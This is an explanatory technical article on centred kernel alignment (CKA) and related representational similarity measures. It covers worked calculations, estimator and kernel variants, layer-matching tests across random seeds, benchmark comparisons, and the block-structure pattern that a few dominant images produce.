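# Reproducibility of CKA and other representational similarity analyses in neural networks

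## What CKA computes and what it means to reproduce a result

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. Representational similarity measures compare two networks by these activations instead of by their final outputs. Researchers feed both networks the same inputs, record the activations at some layer of each, and compute a single similarity score. The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

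Researchers have used such scores to argue that networks with different random starting weights learn the same features, that language models and vision models become more alike as they get bigger, and that one language model is a copy of another. Each claim depends on a score that can change with the inputs, the layer and sometimes the software package. To check a claim, it helps to know what the score measures and what choices were made in computing it.

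### Why units do not line up

A layer's representation of n inputs is an n by d matrix, where d is the number of units in the layer and each row holds the activations for one input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, uses the same definition. The inputs may be images, sentences or prompts, and together they form the probe set. A representation depends on the probe set as well as the network and the layer, so the same layer of the same network gives a different matrix for different prompts.

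Two networks can't be compared column by column, with unit 17 of one matched to unit 17 of the other, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. There is no reason to expect two networks with different random starting weights to have the same feature in the same position, and they may not even have the same number of units. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) identifies this lack of any natural correspondence between hidden units as a key challenge in analysing representations.

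Rows do correspond across the two networks. Row 5, for example, is the same input in both. Kornblith and colleagues therefore compare the inputs with one another inside each network, which gives one table of similarities per network, and then compare the two tables.

### Linear CKA, step by step

Call the two representations X and Y. Both have n rows; their numbers of columns may differ. The calculation has four steps.

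1. Centre the columns. For each unit, subtract its average activation over the n inputs, so that every column sums to zero.
2. Form the tables of inner products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry for inputs i and j comes from multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up. It is large and positive when the two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions. Both tables are n by n, however many units each network has.
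3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.
4. Normalise. HSIC grows if someone multiplies all activations by ten, so divide it by the geometric mean of each table's HSIC with itself.

In kernel form, which works on the tables, this reads

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

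Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the centring matrix (the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry). In the linear case, H changes nothing if the columns already sum to zero. The factor (n − 1)² cancels in the division, so it does not appear in CKA.

The sum in step 3 has a second reading. It equals the sum of squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. That identity gives the feature form, which works on units and needs no n by n table:

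$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both forms give the same number, so a programmer can use the one with the smaller matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially the angle between the two tables. Kornblith and colleagues point out that statisticians already knew the linear version as the RV coefficient (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951).

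A small case can be done by hand. Take four inputs and one unit per network. The first network's activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are (3, 1, −1, −3). Both columns already sum to zero. The first row of K is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the first row of L is (9, 3, −3, −9), so multiplying entry by entry gives 9 + 3 + 3 + 9 = 24. The other three rows give 8, 8 and 24, and the total is 64. The feature form gets there faster: the inner product of the two columns is 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, and its square is 64. The first column's inner product with itself is 4 and the second's is 20. So

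$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{64}{4\times 20}=0.8.$$

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 8/√80, or about 0.89, and its square is 0.8. When each representation has only one unit, linear CKA always equals the squared correlation. This matters when judging whether a reported score is low or high.

CKA can measure similarity between inputs with any kernel function. The usual alternative to the inner product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), under which similarity falls with the distance between two inputs at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. When σ is small, only close neighbours count, so RBF CKA is a more local measure than linear CKA. The kernel also determines what an HSIC of zero implies. A linear HSIC of zero excludes only linear relations between the two sets of activations, while a true HSIC of zero implies full independence if the kernel belongs to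 the class called universal.

### What leaves the score unchanged

A measure is invariant to a transformation if the score stays the same after someone applies that transformation to a representation. Linear CKA is invariant to rotations and reflections of the activation space, because these preserve every inner product between inputs and so leave the tables K and L as they were. Reordering the units is a special case, which solves the problem of unit 17. Linear CKA is also invariant to uniform scaling, thanks to step 4. (For RBF CKA this holds only if the bandwidth scales along with the data, as it does when the researcher sets σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.)

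CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the second unit is multiplied by ten. This loses no information, since dividing by ten restores the original, but linear CKA between the two versions is about 0.71 rather than 1.

There is a reasonable argument that a similarity score should not change when an invertible linear map is applied to a layer's activations, as CKA's can. The next layer's weights can absorb the inverse map, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues agree that the weights can do this, but they give three reasons not to require the score to stay the same. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure with this broader invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation. Such a measure could not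 distinguish between full-rank representations of 1,000 prompts in a layer of 4,096 units. Second, training by gradient descent is sensitive to how activations are scaled. Third, networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, so scale carries information that a fully invariant measure would discard.

The theorem seems decisive for wide layers and few inputs. The other two reasons depend more on what one wants to measure, and CKA's choice has a drawback. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling features reweights what goes into linear CKA, and that adding a redundant feature can introduce a new direction into the table. A score can therefore fall even when neither network has lost or gained anything it uses.

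How strongly scale matters becomes visible when one splits each table into its principal directions, ordered by the variance λ that each explains:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

Each u is a pattern of values over the n inputs, and the squared inner product measures how well a pattern from one network matches a pattern from the other. CKA weights each match by the product of the two variances. A match between two directions that each have ten times the variance of the rest counts a hundred times as much, so a few directions can determine the score.

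### Four other measures

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare brain regions, species and models. RSA builds a table of pairwise distances between inputs for each network, then correlates the entries above the diagonal of the two tables, usually by rank (Spearman correlation). With rank correlation, the score depends only on the order of the distances, so stretching all the large ones does not change it. For the four inputs above, with plain distances, the score is 0.67. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes both RSA and CKA as ways of comparing the same two input-by-input tables.

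Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations, computes the share that the two lists have in common, and averages this share over inputs. The score uses only these lists, so it does not reflect actual distances or how far-apart inputs or clusters lie relative to each other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, so this null baseline does not depend on the number of units. In the four-input example with k = 1, inputs 1 and 4 each keep the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Inputs 2 and 3 each have two equally near neighbours in the second network, so the score can range from 0.5 to 1 depending on how the software breaks ties.

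Procrustes distance takes the most literal approach. Rotate or reflect one representation until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measure what mismatch remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}.$$

Q ranges over rotations and reflections, and the last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. CKA's numerator is the sum of their squares, so a single strong shared direction counts for more in CKA. Procrustes distance ignores only orientation, unless the researcher first centres and rescales the data. In the example, the distance is √8, about 2.83, and scaling both columns to length one reduces it to 0.46. Klabunde and colleagues report that its performance in benchmarks depends strongly on this kind of normalisation.

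Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combination of X's units and the weighted combination of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't depend on how much variance a direction carries, and the theorem above applies when units outnumber inputs. Two common fixes are SVCCA, which drops the low-variance directions before running CCA, typically keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations. In the example, CCA's single correlation is 0.89, the square root of the CKA score.

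The example with four inputs and two columns has now produced 0.8, 0.67, 0.89 and a range from 0.5 to 1, all calculated correctly. The disagreement can be much larger. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey spanning cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, describes a hypothetical system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and a second system with the proportions reversed. Linear regression from one to the other rates them as identical, while RSA rates them as very dissimilar. Which answer is right depends on whether the question is what information is present or what most of the activity represents.

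### The choices behind a reported score

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* sorts the decisions in such a study into five components: the data, the systems, the measurements taken from them, any further embedding of those measurements, and the function that produces the score. The decisions below are the ones that matter in practice when comparing two neural networks.

- Probe set. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of language models on four probe sets. The scores from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed relatively poorly with those from WikiText, a set of encyclopedia text.
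- Number of inputs. With few inputs and many units, the standard estimator of HSIC inflates CKA.
- Token and pooling. A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the researcher has to reduce these to one vector per prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found averaging and taking the maximum stable across models, while taking the last token was unstable in some of them. Averaging has a catch of its own, at least for cosine similarity: *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the result depends on how long the texts are.
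- Layer. Some studies compare all pairs of layers, others only the one before the output, which is cheaper and tells less.
- Measure, including the kernel. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of 14 language models, the two versions correlate at 0.68. The paper counts this as agreement, but it means that either version accounts for less than half of the variance in the other.
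- Estimator. HSIC has several. On the four-input example the standard one gives a CKA of 0.8 and the debiased one gives 0.97. Nobody would run a study on four inputs, but the activations are identical in both cases.
- Number of layer pairs summarised. Two networks with 32 and 40 layers offer 1,280 pairs, and many studies report only the best match. The highest of 1,280 chance scores is higher than the highest of 100, so deeper networks look more alike unless the researcher corrects for the search, for instance by permutation calibration, which shuffles the inputs to see what chance alone produces.

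Papers often leave some of these unstated, and the name "CKA" does not specify even the last steps of the calculation. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined five public code repositories and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found. The versions differ in the kernel, in the estimator of HSIC, and in whether the code returns CKA itself or its arccosine. They then ran each version on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, each with 40 examples and 20 features, where the second dataset was the first plus a known amount of noise. Scores for the same pair varied widely between versions. Simple conversions, such as linear rescaling, could not turn every version into every other, so a reader cannot always translate one paper's CKA into another's. Cloos and colleagues' public code lets anyone check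 which version a given repository computes.

### Three ways to repeat a study, and a question they leave open

Suppose a paper reports a CKA of 0.9 between the middle layers of two language models on 1,000 encyclopedia sentences and concludes that the models process language in the same way. A second team can try to reproduce this result in three different ways.

In a reproduction, a second team reruns the same code on the same data and checks whether it gets 0.9 again. This catches bugs, missing files and undocumented settings, but it requires the first team to have released its code, its sentences and the exact versions of both models. A successful reproduction does not show whether the 0.9 was specific to that set-up.

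The team can also run a robustness check by changing one analysis choice and keeping everything else the same. For example, it could use the debiased estimator instead of the standard one, or the last token instead of the average. If the score falls to 0.4, the original number was correct, but the claim depends more on that choice than it appeared to. If the team switches the kernel and the probe set together, it cannot tell which of them changed the score.

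In a replication, the team tests the claim on new data or new models. The exact value of 0.9 then matters little, because different sentences give different matrices. But the pattern should carry over. For example, these two models should still score higher with each other than either does with a third.

A claim can pass all three and still be wrong, because a correct and stable score may not support the conclusion drawn from it. One reason is that the score has no natural scale. Klabunde and colleagues note that a cosine similarity of 0.95, which sounds close to perfect, still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Linear CKA is also a cosine, between two tables, so the 0.8 in the worked example corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Unrelated representations can also score well above zero. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* therefore uses its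 CKA values only for comparisons across layers, never as absolute amounts of similarity.

The larger difficulty is inferring that two networks work the same way because their representations are similar. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can give the same answers from dissimilar representations. A high similarity score does not guarantee similar behaviour either, because the measure may be invariant to the difference that matters, or the probe set may not reveal it. *Convergence Without Understanding* argues that this happens in practice, in language models that have similar representations but reason differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) raises a related objection in neuroscience, that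 an observer may be able to decode the same information from two populations of neurons that encode it differently. Rerunning the code for an analysis would not reveal either problem.

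## Matching layers across networks trained from different random seeds

To test a similarity score, researchers need representations whose similarity they already know. Networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights, come close to providing these. After training, two such networks have different weights but roughly the same accuracy, and most researchers expect layer 5 of one to resemble layer 5 of the other more than the other's layer 2. Researchers trust CKA largely because of its results on a test of this expectation.

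### The 2019 test

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network for images, each from different random starting weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of each copy, they found the most similar layer in each other copy. A match was correct if the two layers were in the same position. Each network has nine layers, not counting the output layer, so there were 810 searches, and random guessing would get 11% of them right.

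They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would get 8% right. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, and the ranges cover results from four points within a sublayer where they recorded activations.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |
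| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1 to 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5 to 76.5 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalisation) | 22.2 | – |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |

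In the convolutional networks, linear CKA picked the wrong layer in about six of the 810 searches. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's units from the other's and reports the share of variance explained, was wrong in more than half. The CCA variants performed near or below chance. Normalisation also matters a great deal, because without it a layer with large activations can be chosen as the match regardless of what it represents.

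CKA's large lead in 2019 was on convolutional networks. The Transformer results get less attention, although they are closer to what people now use CKA for. On Transformers, every measure did much better than chance, and linear CKA was often not the best. After the residual connection, where the network adds a sublayer's output back to its input, linear CKA matched 73.6% of sublayers and CCA's mean squared correlation matched 95.2%.

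### Why canonical correlation analysis failed

The theorem from the previous section applies to CCA because CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map. Such a measure cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when there are at least as many units as inputs.

Let X and Y be any two representations of the same n inputs in p units, with p at least n and with linearly independent rows. Add p − n further rows to each, chosen so that the enlarged matrices X′ and Y′ are square and invertible. Now define A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation read XA = Y. So an invertible linear map turns X into Y. A measure s that ignores such maps must therefore give

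$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for every third representation Z. Nothing in the argument requires X and Y to have anything in common. X could come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

The theorem does not quite apply to the 2019 test, because Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the widest layers have 16,384 units (32 × 32 positions times 16 channels). But CCA is biased even when layers have far fewer units than there are inputs. For two unrelated representations, its mean squared correlation averages p/(n − 1), where p is the number of units in the wider one and n is the number of inputs. That is about 0.33 for 16,384 units and 0.05 for 2,304. A narrow layer therefore scores higher against a wide layer than against another narrow one by chance alone, which probably helps explain why CCA did worse than guessing. The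 Transformer's layers all have the same width, so this bias does not arise there.

CCA also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. Setting every variance λ in the formula for CKA to 1 gives CCA's mean squared correlation, up to a constant. This equal weighting hurts CCA in the seed test, where the networks share mainly their high-variance directions. In the last layer before the output, CCA averages over all 64 dimensions, but Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared a subspace of only about ten, the same as the number of classes.

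### What CKA misses

CKA passes the seed test by giving most of the weight to the largest directions, and this has a cost. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a measure needs specificity, meaning that it stays low for differences that don't matter, and sensitivity, meaning that it rises for differences that do. (They work with distances, so a CKA of 0.9 becomes a distance of 0.1.)

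The researchers tested sensitivity on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted principal components, the directions of variation, from its last-layer activations, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured the distance between the original and reduced representations. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the reduced representation. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than the one between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

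| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 units, so about 115 directions were left when Procrustes distance crossed the threshold, and only about 23 when CKA did. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

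The formulas show why. When someone deletes components from a representation and compares the result with the original,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},\qquad d_{\text{Procrustes}}^2=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i}},$$

where the Procrustes version scales both representations to length one. CKA squares the variances and Procrustes distance does not. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 100 each and the other 758 have a variance of 1 each. Deleting all 758 removes 43% of the total variance. CKA between the two versions is still 0.996, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.49 on a scale that ends at 2.

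Procrustes distance is worse than CKA at matching layers across seeds. In pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds, CKA placed layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other network than to layers 4 or 10 in its own. Under Procrustes distance, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart only when compared with layers four or five away in its own network. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was further from its counterpart than from any other layer in its own network.

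Both checks rely on intuition about which differences matter, so Ding and colleagues then used behaviour as the standard. They chose the most accurate representation in a set as the reference, and computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy.

| What varied (language models) | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
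| Seed and layer, sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, HANS test | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, antonym test | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds, number test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, which is what the 2019 test measured. It did worse than other measures when components were missing. Procrustes distance always scored close to the best measure, and it averaged 0.58 over all the language tests against 0.56 for CKA, so its strength is consistency rather than a large advantage. On image models the two averages were nearly equal. None of the measures was much use on the tests in the last two rows.

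The HANS row covers 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and were trained further with different seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary test data. HANS contains sentence pairs that are hard for models relying on superficial cues, such as shared words. On the part of it that Ding and colleagues used, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances that tracked these differences in accuracy were computed from activations on ordinary sentences. So some of the variation counted as noise in the seed test reflects real differences between models.

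### Twenty-four measures and two kinds of ground truth

Ding and colleagues tested three main measures on a few types of model. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built the *ReSi* benchmark with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering graphs, language and images. They used two kinds of ground truth.

Grounding by prediction checks whether pairs of models with more different outputs also have less similar representations. The pairs come from ten models that differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test uses the difference in accuracy. Another uses differences in the answers to individual inputs, since two models can both be 90% accurate and make different mistakes. A weakness is that the final classifier, rather than the representation, may cause a difference in outputs.

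For grounding by design, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models in different ways and checked whether models from the same group score as more similar than models from different groups. In one test the groups differ in how many training labels are random, in another in how reliably an artificial shortcut predicts the label, and in a third in how heavily the training data are altered. A fourth test checks whether neighbouring layers of one network score as more similar than distant ones. Comparing groups only works if the training differences changed what the models learned, so the researchers dropped groups whose accuracies they could not tell apart.

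No measure did well everywhere. CKA came first in language, eighth in images and eleventh in graphs by median rank over all the tests. Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours, was the best choice for images.

The language tests used BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a more recent model with 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The results below are for CKA on two of the models, computed from a single token's activations for each input.

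| Test | BERT, SST2 | BERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, SST2 | SmolLM2, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (correlation) | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Output difference (correlation) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Random labels (separation) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts (separation) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Altered training data (separation) | 0.61 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Layer order (correlation) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

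Separation is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. A random ordering of the pairs would give about 0.29 with three groups of five models and about 0.44 with two groups of five.

CKA does very well on layer order, the test closest to the one from 2019, but is much less reliable on the others. For BERT on film reviews, its separation for shortcuts is 0.38, barely above the 0.29 of a random ordering, while three nearest-neighbour measures reach 0.64. For SmolLM2 on MNLI, CKA is almost unrelated to how much the models' outputs differ (0.08), while the average cosine similarity after a Procrustes rotation reaches 0.66. The choice of token also matters, since averaging over all tokens lowers CKA's separation for random labels from 0.84 to 0.43 in ALBERT on MNLI. CKA's first place in language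 makes it a sensible default, but someone who wants to detect a particular kind of difference should check the result for that test.

Klabunde and colleagues released their code and trained models, and others have used the benchmark to test new measures. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) rewrote CKA's tables of similarities as random walks between inputs, which let them merge several layers of a network before comparing it with another. Their measures achieved the best results so far in several of the benchmark's settings, including tests of how well scores follow accuracy and outputs in language and image models.

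### One name, several calculations

*ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the code first scales each representation to length one. In the random-label test on BERT with film reviews, separation is 0.49 for the scaled version and 0.86 for the unscaled one. If a paper reports "Procrustes distance" without mentioning the scaling, the term could refer to either version.

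Cloos and colleagues found 12 versions of CKA in five code repositories, and these versions cause the same problem. A hand calculation on the four-input example from the previous section, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, 1, −1, −3), can show how the estimator of HSIC changes the score.

The standard estimator, which gave 0.80, includes the diagonal of the two centred tables, where each input is compared with itself. Its sums are 64 for the two networks together, and 16 and 400 for each network with itself. Lange and colleagues (2022) proposed an estimator that leaves out the diagonal, which reduces the three sums to 44, 12 and 236 and raises CKA to 44/√(12 × 236), or about 0.83. The unbiased estimator of Song and colleagues (2007) removes the diagonal before centring and adds correction terms, which raises CKA to 0.97.

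Some code then returns the arccosine of the score, because that satisfies the mathematical definition of a distance.

| HSIC estimator | CKA as a score | CKA as an angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lange and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.24 |

All six numbers describe the same eight activations under a linear kernel. The angle decreases as the score increases, and identical representations have a score of 1 and an angle of 0. The version that Cloos and colleagues list from the netrep package returns the angle, so anyone who mistakes its output for a similarity will rank the pairs backwards.

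A reader can undo the arccosine by taking the cosine. Converting between estimators is harder. Cloos and colleagues know of no straightforward way to get the unbiased estimator from code for the standard one by changing only the inputs or outputs. Their collection covers about 100 measures from 14 packages. Each measure's name includes the kernel, the estimator and the form of the output, and a user can run the same measure from two packages to check whether the results match. Researchers could use this kind of name in their papers with almost no extra effort.

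### What passing the seed test establishes

A measure that passes this test detects something about a layer's position that stays the same across seeds. That is a real achievement, since CCA did badly on the convolutional networks. But passing depends only on which layer scores highest. A corresponding layer that scores 0.30 when the next-best layer scores 0.29 counts as much as one that scores 0.95 when the next-best scores 0.40, so passing doesn't show how to interpret a CKA of 0.9.

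A layer's position can also be identified from properties that have little to do with what the layer represents, such as its size. The nine layers of Kornblith and colleagues' convolutional network come in only five sizes. A rule that matched layers by number of units, and guessed among layers of equal size, would find the right layer 56% of the time without using any activations. Linear regression finds it only 45.4% of the time. CKA's 99.3% is far above what this rule could achieve, but a measure can still pass much of the test without comparing what the layers represent.

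The HANS result raises a different problem with the seed test, which relies on the assumption that networks trained from different seeds are essentially the same. If one model gets almost every HANS question wrong and another gets more than half right, a measure that rates them as identical would pass the seed test despite missing an important difference between them.

Recent studies of language models find that CKA patterns are stable across seeds, but they measure stability in different ways. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses three networks trained from different seeds. It computes a table of CKA scores between the layers within each network, and the tables correlate above 0.99. Because no score compares one network with another, two networks that represent quite different things could have nearly the same table if similarity fades with the distance between layers in both. *Unraveling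 Syntax* (2025) compares networks directly, using 30 seeds and 435 pairs of language models, but its appendix cautions that CKA does not identify which features the models share. A high score between seeds is therefore weak evidence that networks learn the same features, and supporting that claim requires evidence about particular features.

Most uses of CKA also go beyond what the seed test can check. Two language models from different companies may differ in depth, width and training data, and nobody knows in advance which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour measures emphasise different aspects of a representation. A few unusual inputs can change CKA a great deal, and the measures can disagree about seven-billion-parameter models just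 as they do about BERT. Because the correct match is unknown, researchers cannot settle such a disagreement by checking which measure found it.

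## Large blocks of similar layers caused by a few inputs

In 2020, researchers at Google used CKA to compare every layer of an image network with every other layer. In very wide or very deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers scored close to 1 with each other. Two years later, the same researchers traced this pattern to a small share of the test images, many of which had the same background colour.

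### The block and the minibatch estimator

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets, which are convolutional image networks with residual connections. The networks they trained on CIFAR-10 had 14 to 164 convolutional layers and were up to ten times the standard width. They computed CKA for all pairs of layers in each network and plotted the scores as a heatmap, where each cell's colour shows how similar two layers are.

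The similarity heatmaps of small networks showed a checkerboard pattern, because representations just after a residual connection resemble each other more than they resemble those in between. The heatmaps of larger networks showed a large square of high similarity, which Nguyen and colleagues called the block structure, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections.

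Computing these heatmaps requires a lot of memory, since linear CKA needs the activations of all the test images at once and the deepest networks have hundreds of layers to compare. The researchers therefore split the images into small batches and combined the results:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\;\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

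K_b and L_b are the two tables of inner products for batch b, and HSIC₁ is the unbiased HSIC estimator from Song and colleagues. The analysis used batches of 256 images and ten passes through the test set, which was shuffled each time.

The bias of the standard estimator depends on the number of inputs, so the score would change with the batch size. The unbiased estimator, HSIC₁, avoids this because it is an average over all groups of four different inputs, and every group is equally likely to be in the same batch. The batch average therefore has the same expected value as HSIC₁ on the full dataset, and it converges to that value with more passes.

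The formula adds up the HSIC values and divides once at the end. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, found that computing CKA in each batch and averaging the scores is less accurate. With batches of 100, averaging per-batch scores produced errors between 0.01 and 0.1 across the measures they tested.

### What the block first seemed to mean

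Nguyen and colleagues linked the block to networks that are large relative to their training data. When they trained on only part of CIFAR-10, the block appeared in narrower and shallower networks too.

They also found that layers inside the block had one dominant principal component, a single direction that explained most of the variance in their activations. The layers shared this component, and removing it nearly eliminated the block. Sharing one such component can be enough to bring CKA close to 1. Suppose the first component explains 90% of the variance in each of two layers, and ten others explain 1% each. If the layers share only the first component, the formula that splits CKA into principal components gives a CKA of 0.81/0.811, or about 0.999.

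Two further experiments suggested that some of these layers were redundant. Linear probes for the image's class hardly improved from one layer to the next inside the block. Deleting layers from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but a larger effect in networks without one. In a blog post with the same title, Nguyen (2021) wrote that layers in the block may refine the network's representations less efficiently than expected.

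The researchers plotted five seeds each of the deep and the wide network, and the block appeared in all ten, so it seemed to be a regular product of training. That made it hard to explain why, when they compared networks from different seeds, layers inside the block were highly dissimilar while layers outside it showed some similarity. The code is public in Google Research's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* repository, although a copy of its README contains only a note that further documentation is "forthcoming".

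### A few images with the same background

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked for the images responsible for the dominant component. They projected each test image's activations onto the component. In networks with a block, most images had small projections, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. The researchers called these images "dominant datapoints".

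In one ResNet with 164 convolutional layers, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, while in a second network that differed only in its seed, they had white backgrounds. To test whether colour was responsible, the researchers filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. The plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photograph it came from, while a plain white one had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

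The researchers then left out the 10% of images with the largest projections and recomputed the heatmaps for the same networks. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one of them leaving out the top 1% was enough. Three runs of one architecture is a small sample, but the researchers found the same effect in a wide network and with cosine and RBF kernels.

This also explains the odd result across seeds. Within one network, the same blue images have huge activations in successive layers, so those layers share a dominant component and CKA between them is high. In the other network, white images have the huge activations instead, so the dominant components differ between the networks and CKA is low. Both scores mostly reflect a small minority of the images.

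A heatmap can stay stable while the layers' representations change. In one network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the heatmap changed little after epoch 20. But the dominant images kept changing, and the representations in the block were still quite different from their final form throughout the first half of training.

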